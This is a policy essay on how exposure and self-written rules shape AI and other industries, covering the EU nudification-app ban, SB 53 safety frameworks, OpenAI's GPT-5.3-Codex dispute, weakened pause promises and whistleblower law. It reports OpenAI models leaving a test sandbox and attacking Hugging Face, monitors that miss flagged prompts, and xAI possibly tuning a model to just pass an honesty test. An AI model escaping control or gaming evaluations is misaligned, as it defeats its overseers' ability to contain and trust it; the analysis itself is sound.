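The European Commission's November 2025 proposal to simplify the AI Act did not include a ban on AI nudity apps, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. On January 15, 57 MEPs from the centre right to the far left asked for one, according to MLex's *EU lawmakers call for banning AI-generated nudity apps under AI Act* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told some MEPs that existing laws already offered a degree of protection, according to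 Agence Europe's *Explicit ban on AI models that generate sexual deepfakes*. France and Spain pushed for the ban anyway, and Germany and Slovakia joined them in threatening to block the whole package without it. Parliament gave its final approval in June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act*.

The ban has applied since December 2, 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) prohibits putting a system intended to produce such material on the EU market. The ban also covers a general image generator if this misuse is foreseeable and reproducible and the provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. Using any system for this purpose is also illegal. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Stanciuc, 2026).

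The ban covers only realistic images of intimate parts or sexually explicit activity, so some of what Grok's users did remains outside it. While the text was still being negotiated, Seck and Maier warned that many of the Grok pictures showed women in bikinis and might not be covered. Companies may also keep developing the underlying technical ability.

National authorities will do most of the enforcement. Germany has given the job to its Federal Network Agency, which received more than 40 new posts for its AI duties, according to Koever. On the first day, the Commission also used the Digital Services Act to ask Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta how nudification apps reach people through their services. Nobody can yet know whether the ban will reduce the number of images, especially since anyone can run and modify an open image model at home.

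### Why famous cases mislead

People remember LuxLeaks and the Grok scandal partly because something happened afterwards, so well-known disclosures are a poor sample for judging how often exposure leads to change. Suppose 100 lawful practices come to light and 10 of them change as a result. If 8 of those 10 become famous, but only 9 of the other 90 do, then 8 of the 17 famous cases (47%) led to change, compared with 10% of all cases.

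Leakers and editors add to the bias. Employees take a serious risk only for something that seems likely to matter, and editors prefer stories with visible victims. The bias can also go in the opposite direction, because companies rarely make the news when they quietly fix a problem after a researcher emails them. Meta's chatbot standards, the Tumbler Ridge shooting and Project Lily all received heavy coverage, so they cannot show what usually happens when an AI practice becomes public.

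Crediting a disclosure with a later change is even harder because leaks often come when people already care about a subject. The Commission had opened its inquiries into Fiat and Amazon before LuxLeaks, and the world's larger economies had been working on corporate tax avoidance since 2013. Some version of the 2015 directive might have passed without the leak, though probably not as quickly.

Tonsor and Olynk avoided part of the problem by counting routine articles along with scandals. O'Donovan and colleagues studied every listed company they could identify in the files, including those that never made a headline. Both teams found smaller average effects than the famous cases might suggest, but neither measured how often a practice stops. To measure that, a researcher could take every undercover video that one group released over ten years and check what had happened to each practice five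 years later. The researcher would also need a comparison set of similar practices that nobody had filmed.

### Conditions that seem to favour change

Until somebody does this work, the cases can only suggest what helps a disclosure change a practice. Campaigners and scholars often point to victims the public can identify, a cheap alternative to the practice, and an authority that can enforce a change. The table applies these conditions to six disclosures.

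| Practice | Identifiable victims | Cheap alternative | Enforcer | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slaughtering downer cattle for food, US | No | Yes | Yes | Ban in 2009 |
| Killing male chicks, Germany | No | Almost ready by 2019 | Yes | Ban from 2022 |
| Killing male chicks, US | No | From 2024, for brown eggs only | No | Some voluntary change; a law against filming in Iowa |
| Luxembourg's tax rulings | No | Not for the companies | Partly | Authorities share rulings, which remain lawful |
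| Nudification tools, EU | Yes | Partly, through filters | Partly, before the ban | Partial voluntary change, then a ban |
| OpenAI's silence about violent threats | Yes | Disputed | No | Voluntary change; no duty to report so far |

The best-supported explanation for why a lawful practice changes after exposure is that a cheap alternative exists. The German court said in effect that hatcheries could keep killing chicks only until they had another option, and American meat companies asked for the downer ban once it cost less than the scandal. But pressure can also produce the alternative. The German government spent millions of euros on research into sexing eggs because the killing had become a political embarrassment.

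Identifiable victims seem to matter less than campaigners assume. Germany banned the killing of chicks that no one could identify individually, while Canada still has no duty to report threats, even after a shooting whose victims were identified. In experiments, people give more to one named victim than to a statistic, but a 2016 review by Seyoung Lee and Thomas Feeley found a small average effect, a correlation of 0.05. Those experiments mostly measured donations and willingness to help, which may be a poor guide to what legislators do.

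The effect of having an enforcer is hard to separate from the effect of political will, because governments that want a practice to stop tend to give somebody the power to stop it. Six cases are also far too few to test three conditions, especially when the person filling in the table already knows how each case ended.

The table leaves out luck, which may matter as much as the factors it lists. When the Grok images appeared, the EU was already rewriting its AI Act, and supporters of a ban could attach it to a bill that other governments badly wanted. Canada's AI and online harms bills had died 13 months before the Tumbler Ridge shooting, so its government had to start again.

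## When companies write the rules they are held to

Some new laws adopt an industry's own standard instead of replacing it. A harmful practice can then be lawful simply because it is standard in the industry.

Cruelty laws in many American states work this way for farm animals. Iowa's exemption for customary husbandry protected the hatchery in the 2009 video. Pennsylvania exempts normal agricultural operations, which it defines by what farmers do "year after year". In "Foxes in the Hen House" (2004), the lawyers David Wolfson and Mariann Sullivan argue that such exemptions let the industry decide what counts as cruelty.

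Suppose a farmer invents a cheap but painful way of handling pigs. At first a prosecutor could bring a charge, because no other farm uses the method. If it saves money and other farms copy it, it becomes customary and stops being a crime, without any legislator voting on the change or any official having to examine the method.

Farmers have a reasonable argument for some kind of exemption from cruelty laws. These laws often forbid "unnecessary" suffering or use a similarly vague term, so without an exemption one prosecutor could make criminals of a whole state's farmers for castrating or dehorning animals. But a list of permitted methods would give farmers the same certainty, and somebody would have to defend each method on it.

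Some judges have refused to accept farming practices as humane just because they are common. When McDonald's sued two British campaigners for libel, an English judge ruled in 1997 that he could not treat normal farming practice as acceptable by definition, because that would leave the food industry to decide what was cruel. New Jersey's legislature told the state's agriculture department to write humane standards, and the department exempted any routine practice commonly taught at veterinary schools or agricultural colleges. The state's Supreme Court struck down the exemption in 2008 because the department had not examined the practices itself.

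### What SB 53 leaves to the developer

California's SB 53 also relies on rules that the industry writes, although it creates a new duty. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), puts its main duties on "large" frontier developers, which are companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and had over $500 million in revenue the year before. Each must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework covering ten subjects, including how the company decides that a model is dangerous, what it does then, how it protects unreleased models from theft and how it manages the risks of using its models internally. The law also gives industry custom a role by requiring each company to describe how it incorporates "industry-consensus best practices".

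SB 53 doesn't define how much risk is acceptable or which safeguards a company must use. A developer can set its own limits in its framework and later loosen them, provided it publishes the revised framework and a justification within 30 days. A developer that violates its framework is liable for up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the attorney general can sue for the penalty.

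This is more generous than the farming exemptions in that an AI company can follow a framework that no other company uses, while a farmer has to show that other farmers use the same practice. But the framework is public, and the company must follow it until it publishes a change. Five weeks after SB 53 took effect, this allowed outsiders to accuse OpenAI of breaking its own rules.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

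OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, on February 5, 2026. It was the first model the company treated as having "High" capability in cybersecurity, which means roughly that it could automate attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. OpenAI wrote in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) that it had no definitive evidence of this ability but could not rule it out.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out the consequences of a High rating in a table. One column lists the required safeguards, including protection against misalignment (the danger that a model works against its developers' intentions) before large-scale use inside the company. This requirement has no conditions. According to another column, which describes the risk, a model able to get around OpenAI's controls could undermine the company's management of every other risk, but only "in conjunction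 with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction.

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, read the safeguards column literally. It said OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing the model without the required protection, according to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*. OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. In the system card, it called its own wording "ambiguous" and said it had meant to require the safeguards only for models with both High cyber capability and long-range autonomy. It believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that autonomy. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, responded that the documents did not look ambiguous to him.

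The Midas Project's reading fits the wording better, since a company that wants to make a requirement conditional can easily write the condition next to it. OpenAI's reading has some support from the table's purpose, because the only danger described there that calls for these safeguards depends on autonomy.

The facts are more awkward for OpenAI, which admitted that it had no robust test for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes. The same system card reports that the model's results in simulated networks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy", and that US government testers saw it make progress over tens of hours. When OpenAI was unsure about the model's cyber capability, it assumed the worst, but it did not do so for autonomy. It also conceded that its monitoring of internal use, which did not happen in real time, was inadequate for the kind of safeguards report its framework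 describes. None of this means that the model did harm, and OpenAI thought the monitoring suggested a low tendency to misbehave.

When an insurance policy is ambiguous, courts usually interpret it against the insurer that wrote it. SB 53 has no such rule for safety frameworks, so a judge would have to decide how strictly to read a document that the defendant wrote for itself. The law does excuse false statements that a company made reasonably and in good faith, but that exception doesn't cover a failure to follow its framework.

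No judge has had to do so yet. The attorney general's office told Nolan it could not confirm or deny an investigation, and Bonta does not appear to have announced a decision about the model since. His November suit against OpenAI mainly concerns the Hugging Face attack. Even a finding against OpenAI might have cost it little. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, puts the company's value at $730 billion, so the maximum penalty for one violation would be less than 0.0002% of that. Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, which brought the complaint.

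Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, had already studied what the framework requires of OpenAI and what it only allows. The conclusion in the title goes a little too far, because parts of the framework are flat requirements. But OpenAI's leaders can reject the advice of the internal group that oversees the framework, and the company initially decides what the requirements mean.

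### The "Critical" level and the second framework

The Preparedness Framework has a higher level, "Critical", at which OpenAI promised to "halt further development" until it had specified adequate safeguards. A model reaches this level in cybersecurity if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new strategies for attacking well-defended targets when given only a broad goal.

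After OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, several safety advocates thought the company had reached this point. For *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has…*, Nolan (2026) asked OpenAI whether the models met the Critical standard, but a spokesperson said only that a review was under way. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, thought the models met the standard on a plain reading. He conceded that the phrase "of all severity levels" left room for dispute, since the flaws the models used might not have been the most serious kind.

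One incident could hardly prove that a model can break into "many" critical systems, but the second test fits better. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that OpenAI had told the models to hack as part of an evaluation, but nobody had told them to leave the test environment or attack another company. The argument would then be about whether Hugging Face was a "hardened" target and whether the strategy was new, under terms that OpenAI chose and is the first to apply.

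On August 7, OpenAI said it could not rule out Critical capability in a different model, Astra (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes OpenAI's response. The company had paused one kind of training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold, as was a significant amount of other work on Astra. Some training and testing of Astra continued under stricter security.

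This expensive response suggests that companies sometimes obey rules they have written for themselves. But OpenAI did not halt all the work, and it decided which work could continue. The company estimated that its new monitoring used extra computing power equal to about 20% of that used by the work being monitored. A competitor with weaker rules could avoid this cost, which gives every company a reason to loosen its own.

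By then OpenAI had also changed which document SB 53 covers. Its official framework under the law is now the *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), which it published on May 28 to meet legal requirements. It kept the Preparedness Framework for practices that go beyond those requirements. The new framework's top tier for cyber risk repeats the Preparedness Framework's definition of Critical almost word for word but leaves out the promise to halt development. Instead, OpenAI promises not to deploy a model whose remaining risks exceed "acceptable" levels, and OpenAI decides what is acceptable. Most of the tiers for loss of control are "exploratory" and may change substantially.

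If OpenAI now broke its promise to halt, it would probably not violate the duty to follow its SB 53 framework. It could still violate the law by misleading the public about how it manages catastrophic risk.

Anthropic had made the same division before SB 53 took effect, writing a separate compliance framework for the law and keeping its older Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary one. Gallagher considers the compliance framework much thinner because it defines levels of risk without tying binding safeguards to them. In February 2026, Anthropic removed its commitment to pause development if it could not meet its safety thresholds. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said the old version had created "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked dangerous capabilities, though he did not think Anthropic had given in to it.

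Companies have weakened other promises to stop, too. OpenAI once said it would not release any model above "medium" risk, but in April 2025 it said it would consider releasing a high-risk model with safeguards, and even a critical-risk one if a rival had already released something similar, according to Fortune (2025). KQED reported that the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause. OpenAI is rewriting its Preparedness Framework again now that its models are approaching the highest levels, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

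### When a company's limits are stricter than the law

In early 2026 the US Department of Defense wanted to use Anthropic's models for all lawful purposes. Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on using them for surveillance and autonomous weapons. OpenAI then made its own deal with the department, which led to protests from users and employees. Sam Altman conceded that the first version was "opportunistic and sloppy" and announced new terms under which the department would not intentionally use the system for domestic surveillance of Americans, "consistent with applicable laws".

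The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, considers these terms weak. It points out that when the official target was a foreigner, the government has long called the collection of Americans' messages incidental, and so not intentional. The bulk phone records programme supports this concern, because officials called it lawful for years before an appeals court disagreed. A supplier that agreed in 2010 to allow any lawful use would have had little basis for objecting to the programme.

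The department's position has some merit, because elected officials and courts have a better claim than a software company to decide what the military may do. But a company can decline to sell a product for a purpose it thinks is wrong. EFF does not want people to depend on either chief executives or Pentagon officials to protect their liberties.

The department then declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the company sued. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures, but in April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a related designation while it considered the case. Meanwhile, the department had found another supplier. A voluntary limit binds only the company that adopts it, so even a strict one may do little to stop the practice.

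### Which rules companies must publish

SB 53 requires developers to publish some of their internal rules, but none of those at issue in the disclosures about Meta's chatbots, the Tumbler Ridge shooting and Project Lily.

| Rule or record | Does SB 53 require publication? | How the public learned of an example |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework for catastrophic risks | Yes, with limited redactions | The company's website |
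| General restrictions on using a new frontier model | Yes, by the time of release | Release documents |
| Catastrophic risk assessments of a new model | A summary, from large developers | Release documents |
| Assessments of risk from internal use | No; the state gets a confidential summary | – |
| What a chatbot may say | No | Reuters obtained Meta's standards |
| When to tell the police about a user | No | OpenAI explained its test after the shooting |
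| Instructions for people who read users' chats | No | A leak to 404 Media |

The best argument for publishing more of these rules is that outsiders can object before anybody gets hurt. The Midas Project could challenge the release of GPT-5.3-Codex within days because it could compare the release with a published framework. OpenAI's test for calling the police got no such scrutiny before the shooting. Publishing a rule also lets the public see later changes to it and tell whether an employee or the rule itself was at fault.

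People planning an attack could use published rules to avoid detection, but a company can publish a rule without explaining how it detects violations. OpenAI did roughly this for GPT-5.3-Codex. It described the kinds of hacking requests it restricts and reported that one monitor caught only 77.8% of the prompts it should have flagged in a deliberately difficult test, but it withheld details that might help attackers. A police referral policy could similarly describe the kind of threat that leads to a report, with examples, and leave out the signals that trigger a review.

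Companies can game published rules too. Gallagher describes how xAI promised in August 2025 not to release a model that lied more than 50% of the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time, and argued the limit did not apply to coding models. A later model scored 49%. This could be a coincidence, or xAI could have worked on the model until it just passed. Either way, outsiders noticed only because the limit was public.

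Trade secrets are a stronger reason for keeping some things private. In December 2025 xAI sued to block another California law, which requires companies to reveal information about their training data. The company argued that its datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). This is plausible for data that a rival could copy, but much less so for a rule about flirting with children or calling the police, which would give a rival almost no commercial advantage. SB 53 already offers a compromise for frameworks by letting companies remove trade secrets and security details, provided they describe the reason for each redaction as far as they safely can and keep the full text for five years.

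The most serious objection is that companies will promise less. The second frameworks at OpenAI and Anthropic suggest this is already happening, though both companies were also under competitive pressure. But publication may not be the main cause, since both had voluntarily published detailed frameworks for years. The thinner versions appeared when the companies could be penalized for breaking them. Legislators could therefore require companies to publish their working rules without fining them for every departure, and rely on the law against deception if a company claims to follow a rule it ignores.

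Companies might still make such rules vaguer or stop writing them down. That would be difficult for the rules that matter most here, because hundreds of contractors cannot rate chatbot answers consistently without written instructions. Meta needed its 200 pages of rules for the same reason. A promise to halt development would be easier to leave unwritten, since only a few executives need to know about it.

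Some critics also want minimum requirements for what the companies' rules contain, because publishing a weak rule doesn't make it stronger. Gallagher compares AI with accounting, where an expert non-profit supervised by a federal regulator writes the standards that American public companies must follow. Dean Ball, a policy analyst, replies that the technology is changing too fast for policymakers to know the best standards, and that SB 53's flexibility is arguably a strength. Ball has a good point about detailed technical rules, but a minimum can be simpler. Legislators could, for instance, require real-time monitoring whenever a company tests a model's hacking ability, and let engineers decide how to do it.

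OpenAI now supports something similar. In August 2026 it asked California to require stronger cybersecurity and monitoring of new models during training and testing, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). It had lobbied against SB 53 the year before. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, warned that such requirements could protect OpenAI from smaller competitors that cannot afford to comply, though he thought they might also be necessary. His warning would be more convincing if the requirements applied to small companies. If legislators kept SB 53's revenue threshold, a start-up would not have to comply until its annual revenue exceeded $500 million.

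## What employees may reveal

Employees know many of the rules that AI companies keep private, but some have signed contracts that stop them from talking. In May 2024 the news site Vox revealed the agreements that OpenAI gave to departing staff. According to a passage quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, the agreements forbade them to criticise the company for the rest of their lives, or even to acknowledge that the agreement existed. Bullock and Arnold point out that the ban covered criticism based on public facts, so it did more than protect trade secrets. Anyone who did not comply risked losing vested equity, a stake in the company that they had already earned.

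This threat is powerful because the industry pays so much in shares. Ganz and Koch cite self-reported figures that put the median pay of Anthropic's engineers at about $557,000 a year, with 44% to 57% of it in equity.

OpenAI backed down within days. It told former employees that it would not cancel their equity, removed the non-disparagement clause from future exit papers and released most of those who had signed it, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). It kept the clause only where the company had also promised not to criticise the employee. Sam Altman said he had not known about the equity provision, but Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent* reported that he and other executives had signed documents containing such terms.

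OpenAI lost very little by dropping the clause, which may explain why it acted so quickly once the clause was exposed. The law stayed the same, so another AI company could still write a similar contract. Bullock and Arnold think courts might refuse to enforce such a contract against a genuine whistleblower, but the prospect of a lawsuit could silence people anyway.

On June 4, 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024). All four signatories who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names. The group wrote that ordinary whistleblower protections "focus on illegal activity", while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. They wanted companies to stop banning criticism over risks and to set up a way to reach the board, regulators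 and independent experts anonymously.

The boldest request in the 2024 open letter "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence" was that companies not punish people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed. The letter accepted that employees should first try an adequate anonymous channel, if one existed, and that companies could protect their trade secrets. But companies can withdraw the promises it asked them to make. An employee who wants lasting protection needs a law, and the laws differ widely in what the employee has to show.

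### The breath-testing machine

English judges had considered leaks that revealed no wrongdoing forty years earlier, in the Court of Appeal's *Lion Laboratories Ltd. v. Evans and Others* (1984). Lion made the Intoximeter, a computerised device that police used to test drivers for alcohol. Two former employees took four internal documents to the press, suggesting that the device had faults that could have led to many wrongful convictions. Lion obtained an order blocking publication until a trial, and the newspaper and the former employees appealed.

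English judges had said since 1856 that "there is no confidence as to the disclosure of iniquity", so an employee could expose a fraud. In 1973 a judge held that the public interest defence covered only serious misdeeds, in a passage quoted in a later judgment on the legal database BAILII. Lion said it had committed no misdeed, and nobody had alleged one.

In *Lion Laboratories Ltd v Evans*, the Court of Appeal allowed publication anyway. According to a digest of the case, Lord Justice Griffiths saw "no sensible reason" to limit the defence to cases of wrongdoing. Lord Justice Stephenson focused on the risk that Lion's machine would help to punish innocent people. A serious question about people's liberty was enough to justify publication, so the court did not decide whether the device was faulty or whether anyone had been wrongly convicted.

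Stephenson also gave reasons for caution. The public is curious about many things it has no need to know, and newspapers make money from that curiosity. Sometimes an employee should go to the police or another responsible body instead of the press.

The ruling concerned whether a newspaper could publish, and it did not stop an employer from dismissing the source. Britain dealt with dismissal later, in the Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998. A worker can qualify for protection under the act if they reasonably believe that a disclosure is in the public interest and tends to show a danger to the health or safety of "any individual". The worker need not show that the danger breaks a law or threatens many people.

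### Raphaël Halet's sixteen documents

Faulty breath tests could put innocent people in prison. By contrast, the documents at issue in *Halet v. Luxembourg*, decided by the European Court of Human Rights in 2023, revealed no physical danger and no breach of Luxembourg's law.

Raphaël Halet worked for PwC in Luxembourg, which prepared multinational companies' tax returns and obtained the tax rulings later exposed in LuxLeaks. In May 2012 a French television programme reported on rulings that another PwC employee, Antoine Deltour, had copied. Halet then contacted the programme's journalist to offer more material. Between October and December he handed over fourteen tax returns and two covering letters. Some of them appeared in a second programme in 2013, and all sixteen went online with the LuxLeaks files in November 2014.

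PwC dismissed Halet and obtained the right to register a €10 million mortgage on his property, although it claimed only a symbolic one euro in damages. In 2016 a Luxembourg court convicted him of offences including theft and breach of professional secrecy, and gave him a suspended nine-month prison sentence and a €1,000 fine. An appeal court dropped the prison sentence but kept the fine. It accepted that Halet had acted in good faith and that the subject was of public interest, but thought his documents contained no "essential, new and previously unknown" information, so the harm to PwC outweighed their value. Deltour, who had disclosed the rulings that started the debate, was recognised as a whistleblower and acquitted of giving them to the journalist.

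Halet argued that his conviction violated his freedom of expression under Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights. A smaller panel of the court ruled against him in 2021, and he took the case to its seventeen-judge Grand Chamber.

The court weighs six factors in such cases, none of which is decisive on its own. It first listed them in a 2008 case about a Moldovan official. They are whether the employee had another effective channel, whether the information was authentic, whether the employee acted in good faith, how strong the public interest in the information was, how much harm the disclosure did, and how severely the employee was punished.

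On public interest, the judges described three kinds of information that can justify a disclosure:

1. Unlawful acts or practices.
2. Acts or practices that are legal but "reprehensible".
3. Matters that provoke a public debate about whether they harm the public interest.

The case for disclosure generally weakens from the first category to the last. The judges introduced the public debate category mainly to cover information about how public authorities work, but they accepted that information about private companies can also be of public interest.

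The judges accepted that Halet could go straight to the media, although courts usually expect an employee to complain internally first. Arranging low taxes was PwC's ordinary and lawful business, so his managers had no legal reason to stop it. The same reasoning would also help someone who objected to Meta's chatbot standards, since the company's own legal and policy staff had approved them.

The Grand Chamber also rejected the requirement that disclosed information be essential and new, because someone may have to raise an alarm several times before anyone acts, and a famous company's tax return is much easier to understand than a complicated ruling. Against the disclosure, the judges counted more kinds of harm than the Luxembourg court had. Besides PwC's reputation, they considered its clients' interests, the theft of the documents and the public value of professional secrecy. PwC had suffered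 no proven lasting damage, and its revenue had grown after one difficult year.

The judges held, by twelve votes to five, that the public interest outweighed this harm and that the conviction violated Article 10. They awarded Halet €15,000 in damages and €40,000 in costs.

In a joint opinion, four of the five dissenting judges objected mainly to the category of public debate, because "anything can fall into this category", even a leader's health or a politician's bank balance. An accountant or doctor with a legal duty of secrecy could not know in advance when that duty would be overridden. They also thought the category unnecessary, because Halet's documents fell under reprehensible conduct. They found it odd that the majority had counted several additional harms against Halet and still decided for him. And they thought it unfair to fault the Luxembourg judges, who had carefully applied the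 court's tests as they then stood. The fifth dissenter, Judge Kjølbro, also rejected the category of public debate.

The examples of health and bank balances are weaker than they look, since the majority had said that curiosity about private lives does not count as public interest. The complaint about the balancing is stronger, because after many pages of principles, the judges did the final weighing in a single paragraph, and another court could have read the same facts differently. Halet waited almost eleven years after his first contact with the journalist to learn that he had been within his rights. But none of the five dissenters argued that the law should protect only reports of illegal conduct.

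### The European directive and the AI Act

The EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive replaces some of this weighing with rules. It covers breaches of EU law in listed areas, including product safety, consumer protection and privacy. It protects contractors, volunteers and job applicants as well as employees. A whistleblower needs reasonable grounds to believe that the information is true and falls within the directive. An authority that receives a report must acknowledge it within seven days and normally give feedback within three months.

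The directive counts an act that "defeats the object or the purpose" of a covered rule as a breach. EU judges developed this idea to deal with abusive arrangements that look lawful on paper, such as artificial tax schemes. It could apply to AI too. Suppose a developer split up its training so that each model stayed just below the computing threshold at which stricter duties begin. Even if the wording of the law allowed this, an employee could report it as defeating the law's purpose.

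On August 2, 2026, the directive's protections began to cover reports of AI Act infringements. Before then, an employee had to connect an AI problem to an area already covered, such as product safety. Ganz and Koch write that the EU's AI Office has also set up the first whistleblowing channel specialised in AI, and both advised on it.

This definition of a breach is still narrower than the protection in Halet. It requires an existing rule whose purpose the practice defeats. A tax arrangement that a government deliberately approved, for example, might be reprehensible without defeating the purpose of any EU rule. The directive does not limit the Convention, however, so an employee whom the directive does not protect could still rely on Article 10.

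### American tests

California's general whistleblower statute covers only suspected violations of the law. SB 53 also protects safety staff at frontier developers who report dangers from catastrophic risks or violations of SB 53 itself, such as a failure to follow the company's published safety framework.

A catastrophic risk has to threaten more than 50 people, or $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of a listed kind. Those kinds include a model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control.

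SB 53 lets a covered employee report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or a manager or covered colleague with power to deal with the problem. A frontier developer may not use a contract to prevent these reports, so an agreement like OpenAI's could not lawfully stop them. The largest developers must also run an anonymous internal channel and give monthly updates to anyone who reports through it.

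A few states have a broader test. Since 2022, New York has protected employees who disclose a "policy or practice" that they reasonably believe breaks a law or poses "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". Before that, the employee had to show an actual violation as well as the danger. The statute covers former employees and many contractors. People must usually try to tell a supervisor before going to a public body, unless, for example, they reasonably believe the supervisor already knows and won't correct the problem.

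The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (S. 1792) would introduce a similar test nationally. It would protect reports of a "failure to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger from AI to public safety, public health or national security. The bill defines such a failure as an "AI violation", even if it breaks no other law. It covers contractors and former workers, and applies well beyond frontier developers. People could report to managers, regulators, law enforcement or any member of Congress, and no contract could take these rights away.

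Under the bill, a worker who suffered retaliation could complain to the Secretary of Labor and, after 180 days without a final decision, sue the employer in federal court. A worker who won would get the job back with double back pay. The bill uses the burden of proof from an aviation safety law. The worker would have to show that the report contributed to the retaliation, and the employer would then need clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report.

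Federal judges have already interpreted the phrase "substantial and specific danger". In 2003 Teresa Chambers, the chief of the US Park Police, told the Washington Post that staff shortages were making parks and a busy parkway less safe. The government fired her. In 2008 an appeals court said that whether such a danger existed depended on the likelihood, timing and possible consequences of the harm, and in 2011 a federal board ordered her reinstatement. Chambers did not have to prove that the staffing levels were illegal. The law protected her even though she had spoken to a newspaper, whereas the AI bill would not protect leaks to the press.

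Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act on May 15, 2025, and the Senate referred it to its Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions Committee. Legisletter's *S. 1792* still listed this referral as the latest action on June 5, 2026. Twenty-two groups have written to the committee's chairman in support, according to *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Grassley's office. The bill will lapse if it does not pass before this Congress ends on January 3, 2027.

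### One engineer under each test

Suppose an AI company lets its chatbot write extreme fasting plans for any adult who asks, because users dislike refusals. An internal study predicts that about 20 users a year will need hospital treatment as a result. No law forbids the policy. An engineer discloses the policy and the study, but no users' chats, and the company fires the engineer for it. The table gives the likely result under each law if that law applied where the engineer worked.

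| Law | Would it protect a report to an official? | Would it protect a leak to a newspaper? |
|---|---|---|
| California's general statute | Only if the engineer reasonably suspected a violation | No |
| SB 53 | No | No |
| New York's statute | Probably | No |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act, if passed | Probably | No |
| EU Whistleblower Directive | Uncertain | Uncertain, and usually only after a report to an authority |
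| UK Public Interest Disclosure Act | Probably, if the regulator deals with such matters | Possibly, under stricter conditions |
| European Convention, as applied in Halet | Probably | Probably |

The answer is clearest under SB 53, which would not treat the policy as a catastrophic risk. Even if the policy sent 5,000 people to hospital, they would have fallen ill after separate conversations rather than in a single incident, and a fasting plan isn't one of the causes the law lists. The company's safety framework would not help the employee either, since SB 53 requires it to cover only catastrophic risks.

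Under California's general statute, an engineer who wrote, "I know this is legal, but it will hurt people," would probably have no protection. A colleague who reported the same policy in the reasonable but mistaken belief that it was illegal would have some. The Unfair Competition Law is so broad that a lawyer could often help an engineer form such a belief. But few engineers consult a lawyer before they first complain to a manager, and it is uncertain whether a court would accept a suspicion of "unfairness" as a suspected violation.

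In New York, or under the federal bill, the two sides would argue over whether the danger was substantial and specific. The study helps the engineer because it identifies a cause and predicts a number of injuries. The company would answer that 20 injuries a year among 500 million users is one for every 25 million people, and that any product used so widely hurts somebody. Judges could reasonably consider either the total or the rate. The total seems the better measure when the company could prevent the injuries cheaply, since having more users does not make anybody's illness less serious. Under the federal bill, the company could also argue that it had responded "appropriately", perhaps by adding a warning to each plan.

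The EU directive is harder to apply. The AI Act aims to protect health and safety, among other things, but an aim that broad could make almost any harmful practice a breach. A court would probably want the engineer to identify a more specific rule, perhaps one in consumer or product safety law.

Halet offers the best chance of protecting a leak. A policy that the company knows will put people in hospital is easier to call reprehensible than the tax returns leaked in that case, and the engineer has revealed no client's secrets. But the Convention binds only the 46 member states of the Council of Europe, so it does not help someone working in San Francisco. Even in Europe, the result would depend on how much confidential material the engineer took and whether it was needed to make the point. If the company asked an English court to stop a newspaper from publishing, the judge could follow Lion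 and weigh the predicted injuries without deciding whether the company had done wrong.

### What should stay secret

The fasting study would be of little use to a competitor, but an engineer who downloaded a whole folder to get it might also take the chatbot's source code, the kind of trade secret that Bullock and Arnold want the law to protect. Users also have an interest in secrecy, and their position is closer to that of PwC's clients than to that of PwC itself. Whoever gave 404 Media real ChatGPT prompts from Project Lily exposed the same users whose privacy was at stake, although the reporter did not quote the prompts.

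The laws differ in how they treat employees who take documents. The federal AI bill would protect only a "lawful act" of providing information, so an engineer who had broken the law to get the study might lose protection. The EU directive shields people from liability for how they obtained information, unless obtaining it was a crime in itself. Halet won even though the courts treated his copying of documents as theft.

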